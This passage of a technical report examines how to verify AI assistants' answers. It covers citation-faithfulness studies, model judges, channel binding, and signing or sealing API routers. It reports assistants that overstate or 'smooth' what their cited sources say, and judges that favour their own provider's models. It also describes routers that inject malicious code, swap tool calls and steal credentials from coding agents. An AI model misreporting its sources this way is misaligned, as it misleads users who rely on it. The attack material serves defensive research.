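The other three sets gave similar results for most systems, but QUEST did worse on them, with 17% to 23% of its conclusions scoring 4 or more. Every system left out qualifications (a score of 3) more often than it made these larger distortions. In one of the worst examples, a report stated that a way of training AI on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited documents showed that the method reduces both problems but eliminates neither.

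One likely cause is that the systems often do not read the pages they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 34 of its 1,458 cited pages (2%). GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of 496 (19%) and otherwise relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An excerpt that short could easily include "Tickets are refundable until 24 hours before departure" but stop before the exception for Light fares.

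To test this explanation, Singha Roy and colleagues had the two models write their reports again under different conditions. Giving them the full text of the cited documents reduced the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. Telling them instead to match their claims to the evidence reduced it to 26% and 44%, and doing both reduced it to 12% and 25%. Providers could therefore remove more than half of the serious smoothing without waiting for a better model, although reading full documents takes more computation.

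The percentages depend heavily on judgment. When two of the researchers scored the same 73 conclusions, they gave identical scores 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. One of them agreed with GPT-5 on only 62% of the conclusions it scored at 3 or more, so the table probably overstates the problem. GPT-5 also comes from the same company as the two best systems, and language models can favour their own output. The human raters did not know which system had written each conclusion, but 73 conclusions are too few to rule out this bias.

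### Why the figures differ

The studies differ in what they asked the assistants to do, what they counted and who judged the results.

| Study | Task | What counts as one item | Judge | Condition tested | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News questions | A whole answer | Journalists | Support, balance and truth | 45% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | A claim, against all cited pages | Grok 4.1 Fast | Support | 11% |
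| Seo and colleagues | Stack Exchange questions | A citation | GPT-4o mini | Support | 31% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports | A claim, against one cited page | Language model | Support | 23% to 61% for the 11 models from major companies |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Research reports | A main conclusion, against all cited pages | GPT-5 | Support and balance | 27% to 93% |
| Amani and colleagues | Everyday conversations | A claim, against all search results | Language models | Support | 15% or more |

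Failure rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per claim or per answer. Google's summaries averaged about 13 claims each. If 11% of claims failed and the failures fell at random, about 78% of 13-claim summaries would contain at least one failed claim. Failures probably cluster in certain summaries, so the true figure is likely lower. Even so, a rate of 11% per claim is not clearly better than the EBU's 45% per answer, especially since the EBU's figure covers only significant issues.

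Copying a fact from one page is easier than drawing a conclusion from twenty, which is probably a large part of why research reports did so much worse than Google's summaries. The standards for judging claims also varied. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if the source supported it in broader or less specific terms, while Onweller and colleagues failed any claim the judge was uncertain about. Model judges also make errors of their own, and some are much stricter than others.

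The best guide to how far to trust a particular answer is therefore the study that tested answers most like it. The 11% rate is the best guide for a quick fact from a search summary, while the results on smoothing are more relevant to a report that weighs many sources.

### What has improved

The clearest evidence of progress comes from the BBC, which ran its own test before taking part in the EBU study. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the earlier test, whose results the BBC published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of the EBU study. Assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% compared with 3%, so the improvement did not come from avoiding difficult ones. The comparison is approximate because the researchers revised their method between the two rounds.

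Newer models are sometimes less faithful than older ones. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, the share of supported claims rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6, but it fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Singha Roy and colleagues tested some of these, but they measured smoothing, not support. To find out whether support has improved, an auditor would need to repeat Onweller and colleagues' test on each new version.

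### Real pages, inaccurate accounts

Few of these failures involve a source that does not exist. Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of cited links were invented and at least 95% of cited pages came from the assistant's search results. These findings and the high rate of working links in research reports suggest that most of the failures concern support and balance.

The studies are less informative about integrity because the researchers generally downloaded the cited pages themselves instead of recording what the assistant had received. If a website showed the assistant different text, or changed the page before the researchers downloaded it, an accurate claim could look unsupported. Faults in the page reader could also mislead a judge, who would see the full page and blame the model for overlooking text it never received.

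None of the studies tested whether assistants truthfully report their own actions, such as buying a ticket, which requires a different kind of audit. For answers based on web pages, assistants could store a copy of each page as they received it, along with its hash. An auditor could then compare the answer with the copy to find the model's errors, and the copy with the source to find changes to the page.

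## Checking a summary against its source

A signature on a source cannot certify a summary of it, because the signature covers the source's exact bytes and a summary has different ones. Verifying the signature does not check whether the summary keeps the original meaning, which requires judgement.

Adding more signatures doesn't help much. The assistant's provider could sign the summary, but this would only prove who issued it, and the signature would verify even if the summary falsely said "fully refundable". The airline could sign the summary after reading it, but someone there would have to judge whether each answer was accurate.

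The argument holds for free text, but an assistant can get around it for some kinds of content by quoting the source verbatim or by making only claims that a fixed rule can check.

### Letting code copy the words

A model that types out a quotation can get a word wrong, so it is safer to have ordinary code copy the text. The model outputs the name of a document and two positions in it, such as characters 1,204 and 1,262, and a program copies the text between them onto the screen. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but it cannot misquote the passage it chooses. Anthropic's Citations API, which Onweller and colleagues mention, returns character-level references like these. If the airline signed its page, the user's software could verify the signature on the whole page and then confirm that the quotation appears at the referenced positions. Some schemes also allow signatures on excerpts.

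A less strict method is to let the model write the quotation and have code search for it in the source. Hirsch and colleagues did this with their own model judge. Every passage it cited as evidence had to appear word for word in the source text. If one did not, the judge had to try again, and if the judge kept failing, the researchers discarded the case.

Exact words can still mislead, as in the Light fare example. Hirsch and colleagues also tested passages that two research systems had copied from web pages, using a model to check whether the full page supported each one. Necessary context was missing from 3.8% of one system's passages and 6.4% of the other's. Software could display the sentences before and after every quotation, which would let readers see an exception in the next sentence but not one three pages later. A character range also doesn't show that the assistant's own sentence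 follows from the passage in that range.

### Numbers that a program has matched

A program can decide whether two numbers match much more easily than whether two sentences do. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, uses this to control which numbers an assistant's interface may mark as verified. The method has four steps:

1. The retrieval tool fetches records from a database. Each has an identifier and states what it measures, for whom, when, the value and the unit.
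2. The model writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number.
3. A program looks up the record and compares the number with the value in it, under a rule fixed in advance.
4. The interface puts a mark beside each number that matches and a warning beside each that does not. A number without an identifier gets no mark.

The rule can require exact equality, or it can allow rounding, a change of scale (5K for 5,000) or a margin of error if the text includes a word like "about". In Solatorio's example, the World Bank's database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The rounded figure gets a warning under the exact rule but would pass if the rule allowed rounding to two decimal places. The interface works out the mark itself, so a tick that the model types into its answer has no effect.

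The mark can appear on an incorrect claim. The rule compares only values, so "Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69%" would pass if the model attached the Philippine record. A reader would have to open the details to notice the wrong country. The rounding rule also rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, 6.4% matches 5.69% because both become 6. Developers could fix this by comparing the displayed number with the rounded source value.

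The method also depends on the model attaching identifiers, and Solatorio gives no figures for how often models do so. The method suits an airline that publishes its fees as structured data better than one that explains them in prose.

### Claims formal enough to prove

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a similar check for any claim or action whose correctness someone can express in formal logic. The method turns a logical statement into an arithmetic expression that equals zero if the statement is true and is positive if it is false:

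- "*a* = *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
- "*A* and *B*" becomes the sum of their two expressions, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "*A* or *B*" becomes their product, which is zero if either is zero.

Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that cancelling will return *R* euros on a ticket that cost *P*, with a fee of *F*. The claim is correct if *R* = *P* − *F*, which means the expression (*R* − (*P* − *F*))² equals zero. For a 300 euro ticket and a 40 euro fee, an answer of "260 euros" gives 0 and "300 euros" gives 1,600. A cryptographic system then produces a short proof that the expression equals zero. The recipient can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, if necessary, without seeing the private data used in it.

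As Gabbay stresses, the certificate covers only the statement that someone encoded. If the person translating the airline's terms into a formula overlooked the exception for Light fares, wrong refunds would still get valid certificates. Certificates are still an improvement, since many people can inspect one formula that applies to millions of tickets. However, the traveller's phone could redo a simple subtraction itself, so certificates are more useful when the calculation is long or the data is private. Gabbay describes a design but gives no figures for the resources needed to produce the proofs.

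### How automatic checking works

A person or a model has to judge the meaning of most of what assistants write, because it isn't a quotation, a figure from a database or a formula. An automatic checker usually does this in stages.

To check an answer, a reader can split it into claims. For example, "You can cancel until the day before for a small fee" contains one claim about the deadline and another about the fee.

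A checker has to fetch the cited page, and this often fails. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages that ten models had cited. Most failures involved forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. When a checker can't fetch a page, it should report the claim as unchecked, because it has no evidence either way.

Checking a summary means judging whether the page supports the claim, and shared wording is a poor guide to that. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example in which a claim cites a textbook and describes the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum of terms. The textbook defines it as an infinite sum, so the claim would be wrong even if nearly every other word matched.

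**Searching for contrary passages.** A judge that looks only for support can stop as soon as it finds some, so the smoothing test used a second agent. One report that Singha Roy and colleagues examined concluded that a newer way of generating images was more promising than the approach used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a paper the report cited, human raters preferred the newer model, Emu3, to a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the same paper gave Emu3 the lower score on a standard benchmark. Only this stage tests balance, and it is limited to the documents the checker has.

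### What a checker catches and misses

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 20 of which are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Supported | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

A person who rereads only the 26 flagged claims can remove 18 of the 20 bad ones with about a quarter of the work. The remaining 2 are harder to notice because they passed the check.

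False alarms make up a larger share of the flags as assistants improve. If only 5 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag about 14, and only 4 or 5 of those would be unsupported.

An auditor who wants to know an assistant's error rate needs to correct the share of claims flagged for the checker's own mistakes. If the checker flags 90% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones, the true share of unsupported claims is (*f* − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), where *f* is the share of all claims flagged. When the checker flags 26%, the true share is 20%. The correction works only if the auditor knows how often the checker is wrong.

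### How accurate model judges are

Researchers measure this by comparing a judge's verdicts with people's, often using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

The results vary widely. Seo and colleagues' judge scored between 0.79 and 0.88 against the majority view of three people. The judge used by Hirsch and colleagues, which had to choose among several types of error, matched people's verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. The human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.71 with each other, so some of the disagreement reflects unclear cases.

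The difficulty of the material explains part of the variation. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 as judges of 160 answers from four datasets. The two models matched human labels 93% and 88% of the time on short factual answers, but only 58% and 63% of the time on questions that need expert knowledge. A judge could therefore be reliable when checking a claim like "refundable until 24 hours before departure" and poor when checking a summary of a medical trial.

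Judges may also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model judge agreed with researchers on 69% of decisions about whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. The table above, where false alarms outnumber missed errors by four to one, may therefore understate how many errors judges miss. Part of the disagreement came from one system's hard-to-interpret claims, and agreement rose to 75% without them.

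### Errors that judges share

A second checker catches more bad claims only if its mistakes differ from the first's. In the example, a second checker with the same error rates and independent mistakes would miss 10% of the 2 bad claims that the first let through, or 0.2 on average, but false alarms would rise from 8 to about 15. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, both bad claims would still pass.

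Real judges are somewhere in between. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The errors were even more correlated among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

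Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a specialised decision model, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. That test used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so the risk should be smaller when the judge can read the source, although both models can still misread the same sentence in the same way.

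Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point about majority votes, which still aren't checked against a reference known to be correct. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to measure their accuracy and find the mistakes they share. An auditor could use the same examples to estimate the error rates for the correction above.

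### How people use citations

Few people open the sources that an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) covers the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, and their data cannot show that the summaries caused the difference.

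People with more reason to check sources do so more often, but still rarely. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even for ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives average click rates of 5.5% for reports that a model judge rated highly and 3.8% for those it rated poorly. Users clicked links less often in the reports that probably needed more checking, perhaps because they gave up on those reports sooner.

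Citations can increase trust in AI answers even when they are invalid. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime. Some participants saw the answers with links, which were either valid or invalid (invented or broken). Links raised trust on average, with no difference between valid and invalid ones, but the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

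The same experiment tested coloured highlighting that showed the model's confidence in each part of an answer. The highlighting reduced trust, even when it marked some of the text as high-confidence. A provider that wants users to trust its answers therefore has more reason to add links than to disclose uncertainty.

A working link can also lead to a page unrelated to the claim. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations increased trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the problem, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

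### Displays that help people find errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check an AI's answers. They gave 162 participants answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, and made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third read an AI-written explanation of the answer.

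| Display | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% |

The last column is an estimate calculated from the two columns before it and the share of answers that were wrong (30%). The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but their errors differed greatly. People who read the AI explanation accepted almost every answer, including most of the wrong ones. Those who saw the paragraphs caught the most wrong answers but also rejected about 16% of the correct ones.

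The explanations were probably worse than a neutral checker's would have been, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. For answers that were lists or summaries, participants with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. Participants with the full article also did better than those with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

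Where the sources appear on the screen matters as well. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with an AI assistant under four layouts. Participants had to cite at least four sources, yet on average they opened the full text of a source less than once per exchange with the assistant. When answers contained many citations, people wrote better-reasoned essays if a sidebar displayed each source next to the sentence that cited it. With few citations, the sidebar seemed to distract them. A language model scored the essays, and the experiment did not measure whether people found errors.

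Some interfaces go further and link individual phrases in a summary to the matching phrases in the source. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes one called Traceable Texts. For the fare, a sensible design would show the airline's refund clause and the sentences around it beside the assistant's answer, with a link to the full terms. An AI verdict could direct the traveller to the relevant text, but Irons and colleagues' results suggest it should not replace that text.

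### The checker needs the genuine source

All these methods compare the answer with a copy of the source, but they cannot verify that the copy is genuine. A fresh download may differ from what the assistant read, and checking against the assistant's stored copy requires trusting whoever stored it.

Suppose someone had deleted the 40 euro fee from the airline's terms before the page reached the assistant, and the checker used the same copy. Code would quote the altered sentence exactly, a search for contrary passages would find nothing, and even a perfect judge would wrongly confirm that cancelling is free.

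## Channel binding and the assistant in the middle

To rule out changes to a page on its way to the assistant, a user has to know who was at each end of every connection the page crossed. Engineers solved a similar problem for logins with channel binding, which ties a login or signature to one encrypted connection, so that it fails if someone relays it over another. It is meant to expose a man in the middle. An AI assistant occupies that position, but channel binding suits companies that resell access to AI models much better than it suits assistants.

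### A sound login in the wrong connection

Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg (2002), in *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols*, examined the popular practice of modernising old login methods by running them inside an encrypted tunnel. This let organisations keep using credentials they had already issued. New network access protocols, such as PEAP and EAP-TTLS, worked this way. Only the server had to prove its identity when the tunnel was set up.

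The tunnel and the old login could each be secure, but nothing connected them. The server accepted a tunnel before it knew who was at the other end, so an attacker could open one while posing to the user as a network that asked for the old login without a tunnel. The user would answer the server's challenge correctly, the attacker would pass the answer into its own tunnel, and the server would conclude that the tunnel belonged to the user. The attacker never needed the password, because the keys for the rest of the session came from the tunnel. In *Man-in-the-middle attacks in tunneled authentication protocols*, Asokan calls this "a rather obvious flaw" and expresses surprise at how many existing and proposed protocols had it.

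### Tying the login to the connection

The remedy is to make the login depend on the connection. With TLS, it takes four steps:

1. The user's device and the server set up an encrypted connection, which gives both the same secret keys.
2. Each side computes a value *E* from those keys.
3. The server sends a nonce *n*. The device replies with MAC(*K*, *n*, *E*), a short check value that only someone who knows the login secret *K* can compute.
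4. The server does the same calculation with its own *E* and accepts the login if the results match.

A man in the middle has two connections and therefore two values, *E*₁ with the user and *E*₂ with the server. The user's device sends MAC(*K*, *n*, *E*₁), but the server checks for MAC(*K*, *n*, *E*₂). The attacker knows both values of *E* but not *K*, so it cannot compute the second MAC, and the login fails.

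This works only if the attacker cannot make *E*₁ equal *E*₂. *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* (Williams, 2007), which sets out the general rules, makes this a requirement and gives the TLS session ID as an example of a value that fails it. The server assigns the ID, so an attacker posing as the server could give the user the same ID that the real server had given the attacker.

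Williams also distinguishes unique bindings, which identify a single connection, from end-point bindings, which identify the party at one end and can stay the same for years. *Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) defines one of each for general use. The unique binding, tls-unique, is a check value that the two sides exchange as they finish setting up the connection. The end-point binding, tls-server-end-point, is a hash of the server's certificate. It works better when a separate machine handles a website's encryption, because the application can know the certificate without any details of the individual connection.

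The tls-unique binding turned out to have a flaw. Older versions of TLS derived a session's main secret without including the certificate. In 2014 researchers showed that an attacker could give its two connections the same secret, then resume both sessions to make their tls-unique values match. The login would succeed with the attacker still in the middle.

*Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3* (Whited, 2022) defines a replacement called tls-exporter. Each side passes a fixed label to the TLS function that derives keys and gets a 32-byte value. TLS 1.3 always gives each connection its own main secret, so two connections no longer share a value. Earlier versions of TLS need an extension to do this.

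A good value for *E* doesn't guarantee a secure login. *An inconvenient truth about tunneled authentications* (2010) reports that most tunnelled logins, including PEAP, were still open to man-in-the-middle attacks despite their cryptographic bindings.

### Token Binding and passkeys

After a login, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, and whoever holds the cookie counts as logged in. Token Binding, a group of internet standards published in 2018, extended channel binding to cookies. The browser created a key pair for each site and used the private key to sign a value from the current TLS connection. The site tied its cookie to the matching public key, so a thief who copied the cookie could not use it without the private key.

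Google removed its experimental support from Chrome the same year, after deciding that the benefits did not justify the work of maintaining it. Without support from the most popular browser, websites had little reason to adopt the standard. It was also hard to deploy, because a site's load balancer or an office's security appliance often splits the path into separate TLS connections, and the application that issues the cookie then has no access to the browser's connection. Legitimate intermediaries had therefore already made channel binding awkward before AI assistants added another.

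Passkeys, which have replaced passwords on many sites, use a looser check. A passkey is a private key that works for one website. When the site sends a login challenge, the browser adds the address of the site that made the request, and the user's device signs both. If the traveller visits an imitation of the airline's site, the browser normally will not offer the airline's passkey. If it did, the signed data would contain the wrong address and the airline would reject it.

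This check covers the site's name and not the connection, so it works behind a load balancer. It can't, however, expose a man in the middle who has a certificate for the airline's real name that the browser accepts. Passkeys can also sign payments, but a signed login isn't evidence of what the user went on to buy.

### A man in the middle by invitation

An assistant sometimes needs to log in for a user, for instance to see the refund terms that an airline offers to members of its loyalty scheme. The result of strict channel binding would depend on where the assistant runs:

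- **The assistant forwards the traveller's login.** The traveller's phone ties the login to its connection with the assistant, but the airline sees a different connection and rejects the login. The protocol can't distinguish a helpful assistant from an attacker.
- **The assistant logs in from its own server.** If the traveller has given it a credential, the check passes because there is only one connection, from the assistant to the airline. The airline learns that it is dealing with the holder of the credential, but the traveller learns nothing about the answer.
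- **The assistant runs in the traveller's browser.** The connection goes from the traveller's computer to the airline, so the check passes here too, whatever the assistant then tells the traveller.

Channel binding would therefore stop a faithful assistant in one arrangement and accept an unfaithful one in the others. An end-point binding would not help, because the assistant's server has its own certificate rather than the airline's.

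Williams does allow for proxies. A user's login can be bound to the connection between the last proxy on the user's side and the first on the server's side. For an assistant, this would be the connection between its retrieval tool and the airline. That connection would protect the page as it crosses the internet, but not the summary, which the model writes after the retrieval tool receives the page.

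### What an answer can be bound to

The idea behind channel binding can tie an answer to the circumstances in which an assistant gave it, although binding cannot certify the assistant itself. The assistant's provider could sign a record with several parts, each ruling out a particular substitution.

| Part of the record | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the request | Presenting an answer about a flexible fare as an answer about a Light fare |
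| Nonce from the user's device | Replaying last month's answer |
| Session and turn number | Moving an answer from another point in the conversation |
| Hash of the page | Later claiming that the assistant had read a different page |
| Hash of the answer | Changing the words after the provider signed them |

The turn number is necessary because a value from the TLS connection identifies only the connection. Whited therefore forbids applications from using tls-exporter for more than one login on the same connection. An assistant may answer dozens of questions over one connection, so that value alone would not show which answer belonged to which question.

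Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signature that covers most of this record. It ties the complete answer to the request and an optional nonce, but does not include the pages an assistant read. Guan also deals with answers that arrive in pieces, as they usually do on screen. The software calculates a running value

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁, *h*ᵢ),

where H is a hash function and *h*ᵢ is a hash of the *i*th piece and its position. The starting value *C*₀ depends on the request. If anyone removes, reorders or changes a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one. Suppose the model writes "refundable until 24 hours before departure, less a 40 euro fee", and an intermediary cuts the answer off after "departure". The signature would expose the cut. It would not expose the same omission by the model, because the provider would simply sign the shorter answer.

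Guan states that the signature does not prove that an answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions or that a particular model wrote it. A provider could also sign the hash of a page that its model never opened, so the traveller would need further evidence from the airline's side, such as a web proof. Even then, the record would not show that the answer matched the page. It would still be useful in a dispute, because the traveller could show exactly what the assistant answered and which page the provider said it had used.

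Many agents hold an access token that, like a cookie, works for anyone who copies it. DPoP, a 2023 internet standard, ties the token to a key pair. For each request, the agent signs a short statement containing the web address, the time and a unique number, and the airline accepts the token only with a signature from the matching key. If each agent has its own key, the airline can also tell the agent's requests from the traveller's. But the signature doesn't cover the contents of an order or show that the agent picked the right fare.

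### Companies that resell model access

API routers, services that sit between a customer's software and one or more model providers, create almost the same problem as the original one. They let developers use many models through one account, often at a lower price or from a country where the provider does not sell. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25 popular AI applications that could use a custom connection of this kind and found that 23 allowed it.

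A router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider, so it holds every request and answer in readable form. Luo and colleagues point out that customers agree to let the router read their messages so that it can forward them, but not to let it change what the model tells their software to do. Unlike an assistant, a router is supposed to deliver what it receives unchanged, so the right test is to compare what the provider sent with what the customer received.

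In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, added malicious code to answers. Two routers behaved maliciously only under certain conditions, which makes them hard to catch with a few tests. Another 17 accessed login details that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned.

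The researchers also set up poorly secured decoy services to see what traffic would reach them. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and 401 sessions were running in a mode that lets the agent act without asking for approval. A router that seems honest can therefore put its customers at risk by sending their requests through a dishonest service.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 more conventional routers, which had public prices, an English interface and ordinary payment methods. They confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to requests about code and software setup. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because if 2% of routers added malicious code, a sample of 20 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. The requests were also harmless and standalone, so a router that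 adds malicious code only after a particular trigger could have passed.

Wu and colleagues did find less dramatic problems. Seven of the ten cheaper routers and two of the ten others gave answers that differed measurably from the official service's, although the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. A cheaper model could explain these differences, but so could changed settings or instructions. Four routers returned tool calls (structured instructions for software to do something, such as place an order) even though the request had disabled them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) than the official service did for identical requests.

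Testing from outside can easily miss occasional substitution. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from a cheaper model, Luna, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. It detected the substitution 78% of the time when they replaced half the answers, and every time when they replaced all of them.

Checks on the customer's own computer do not fully solve the problem either. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricting an agent's commands and having a model review them helped only partly. Such checks screen for instructions that look dangerous, but a router can substitute one that looks normal.

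### Sealing the router

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose moving the part of a router that handles messages into a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the operator cannot read or change them. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider stay outside. The design, called AEGIS, works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the sealed part and records the hash of the finished program in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
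2. The customer reviews the code, rebuilds the program and checks that it has the same hash.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's computer sends a nonce. The processor returns a signed statement containing the nonce, the hash of the running program and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
4. The customer's program sends the request only if all three are correct.
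5. The sealed part passes the request to one of a fixed list of providers, and passes the answer back, without changing either.

The certificate's hash in the third step is a form of end-point channel binding. Without it, a dishonest operator could get a genuine statement from a sealed router and present it on a connection to an ordinary server. In a sealed router, channel binding serves its intended purpose by showing that the customer's connection ends inside a program whose behaviour the customer has checked.

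AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, a small delay given that a call to a model takes about a second. The same program added 3.7 milliseconds outside the TEE. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request.

Reviewing the code is a larger burden. Xie and colleagues kept the sealed part to 851 lines so that one person or a coding agent could read it. When they planted ten faults to test this, Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Ten faults is a small sample, and someone trying to hide a fault might do it more skilfully. Customers also need to review every new version of the sealed part, though the operator can change billing or account management without affecting it.

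Sealing has other limits. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, and researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns. The sealed program accepts any valid certificate for the provider's name, so an attacker with a fraudulent one, like those issued after the DigiNotar breach, could impersonate the provider. The prototype runs on Amazon's cloud and relies on Amazon's hardware, and Xie and colleagues do not consider physical attacks on the processor. The design also does not convert requests from one provider's format to another's, as routers commonly do, because a program that rewrites messages is harder to check than one that copies them.

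AEGIS needs no help from model providers, but router operators must agree to use it. An honest operator could use it to win customers, but one that profits by substituting cheaper models has a strong incentive to refuse. Sealing will therefore mostly help customers who insist on it.

### Signatures from the model provider

Alternatively, the model provider can sign its answers before the router receives them. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs a message so that the recipient can detect changes made on the way. Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no model provider enforced this kind of cryptographic protection between its model and the customer.

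The scheme that Luo and colleagues propose, sign-c, signs the record

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩,

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the tool calls in the model's answer. The function κ puts the request and the tool calls into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting by a router does not break the signature. A small program on the customer's computer recalculates *b* and blocks the action if the signature does not match.

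A dishonest router could remove the signature and claim that the provider does not sign its answers. The customer's program therefore has to know in advance that this provider signs its answers, and which public key it uses. The program can get this information directly from the provider's website, or its makers can build it in. Removing the signature then causes a visible failure. In tests on widely used router software, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and it increased response time by 0.0167%.

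In the fare example, the model might issue a tool call to buy a flexible ticket. If a router changed "flexible" to "basic", the signature check would fail and the purchase would stop. But sign-c's signature does not cover ordinary prose, which is a large gap for an assistant whose main product is text. The router could change "refundable until 24 hours before departure" to "fully refundable" and the signature would still verify. An optional layer of encryption between the customer and the provider would prevent this, as would Guan's signature over the whole answer.

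| | Sealed router | Signed tool calls | Signed whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it | Router operator | Model provider | Model provider |
| What it protects | Requests and answers | Requests and tool calls | The link between a request and its complete answer |
| Can the router read messages? | No | Yes, unless the customer adds encryption | Yes |
| Can an auditor check it later? | No | Yes, from stored signatures | Yes, from stored signatures |
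| Who the customer must still trust | Provider, chip maker and code reviewers | Provider | Provider |

Signed whole answers are the best choice for checking an assistant, because the customer can store them and show them to an auditor. A sealed router provides proof only to the customer connected at the time, but it keeps messages private and can be used without waiting for providers to act. A customer could use both.

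All three protect what the model wrote on its way to the customer, but they can't detect changes made to the page before it reached the model. Detecting those changes requires evidence about the connection between the airline and the assistant.

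## Proving what a website sent to the assistant

Suppose the traveller complains that the assistant never mentioned the 40 euro fee, and the assistant's company produces a saved copy of the airline's page with no fee on it. The company could have edited the copy. Even a recording of the encrypted session would not prove what the airline sent, because the company could have made up the recording too.

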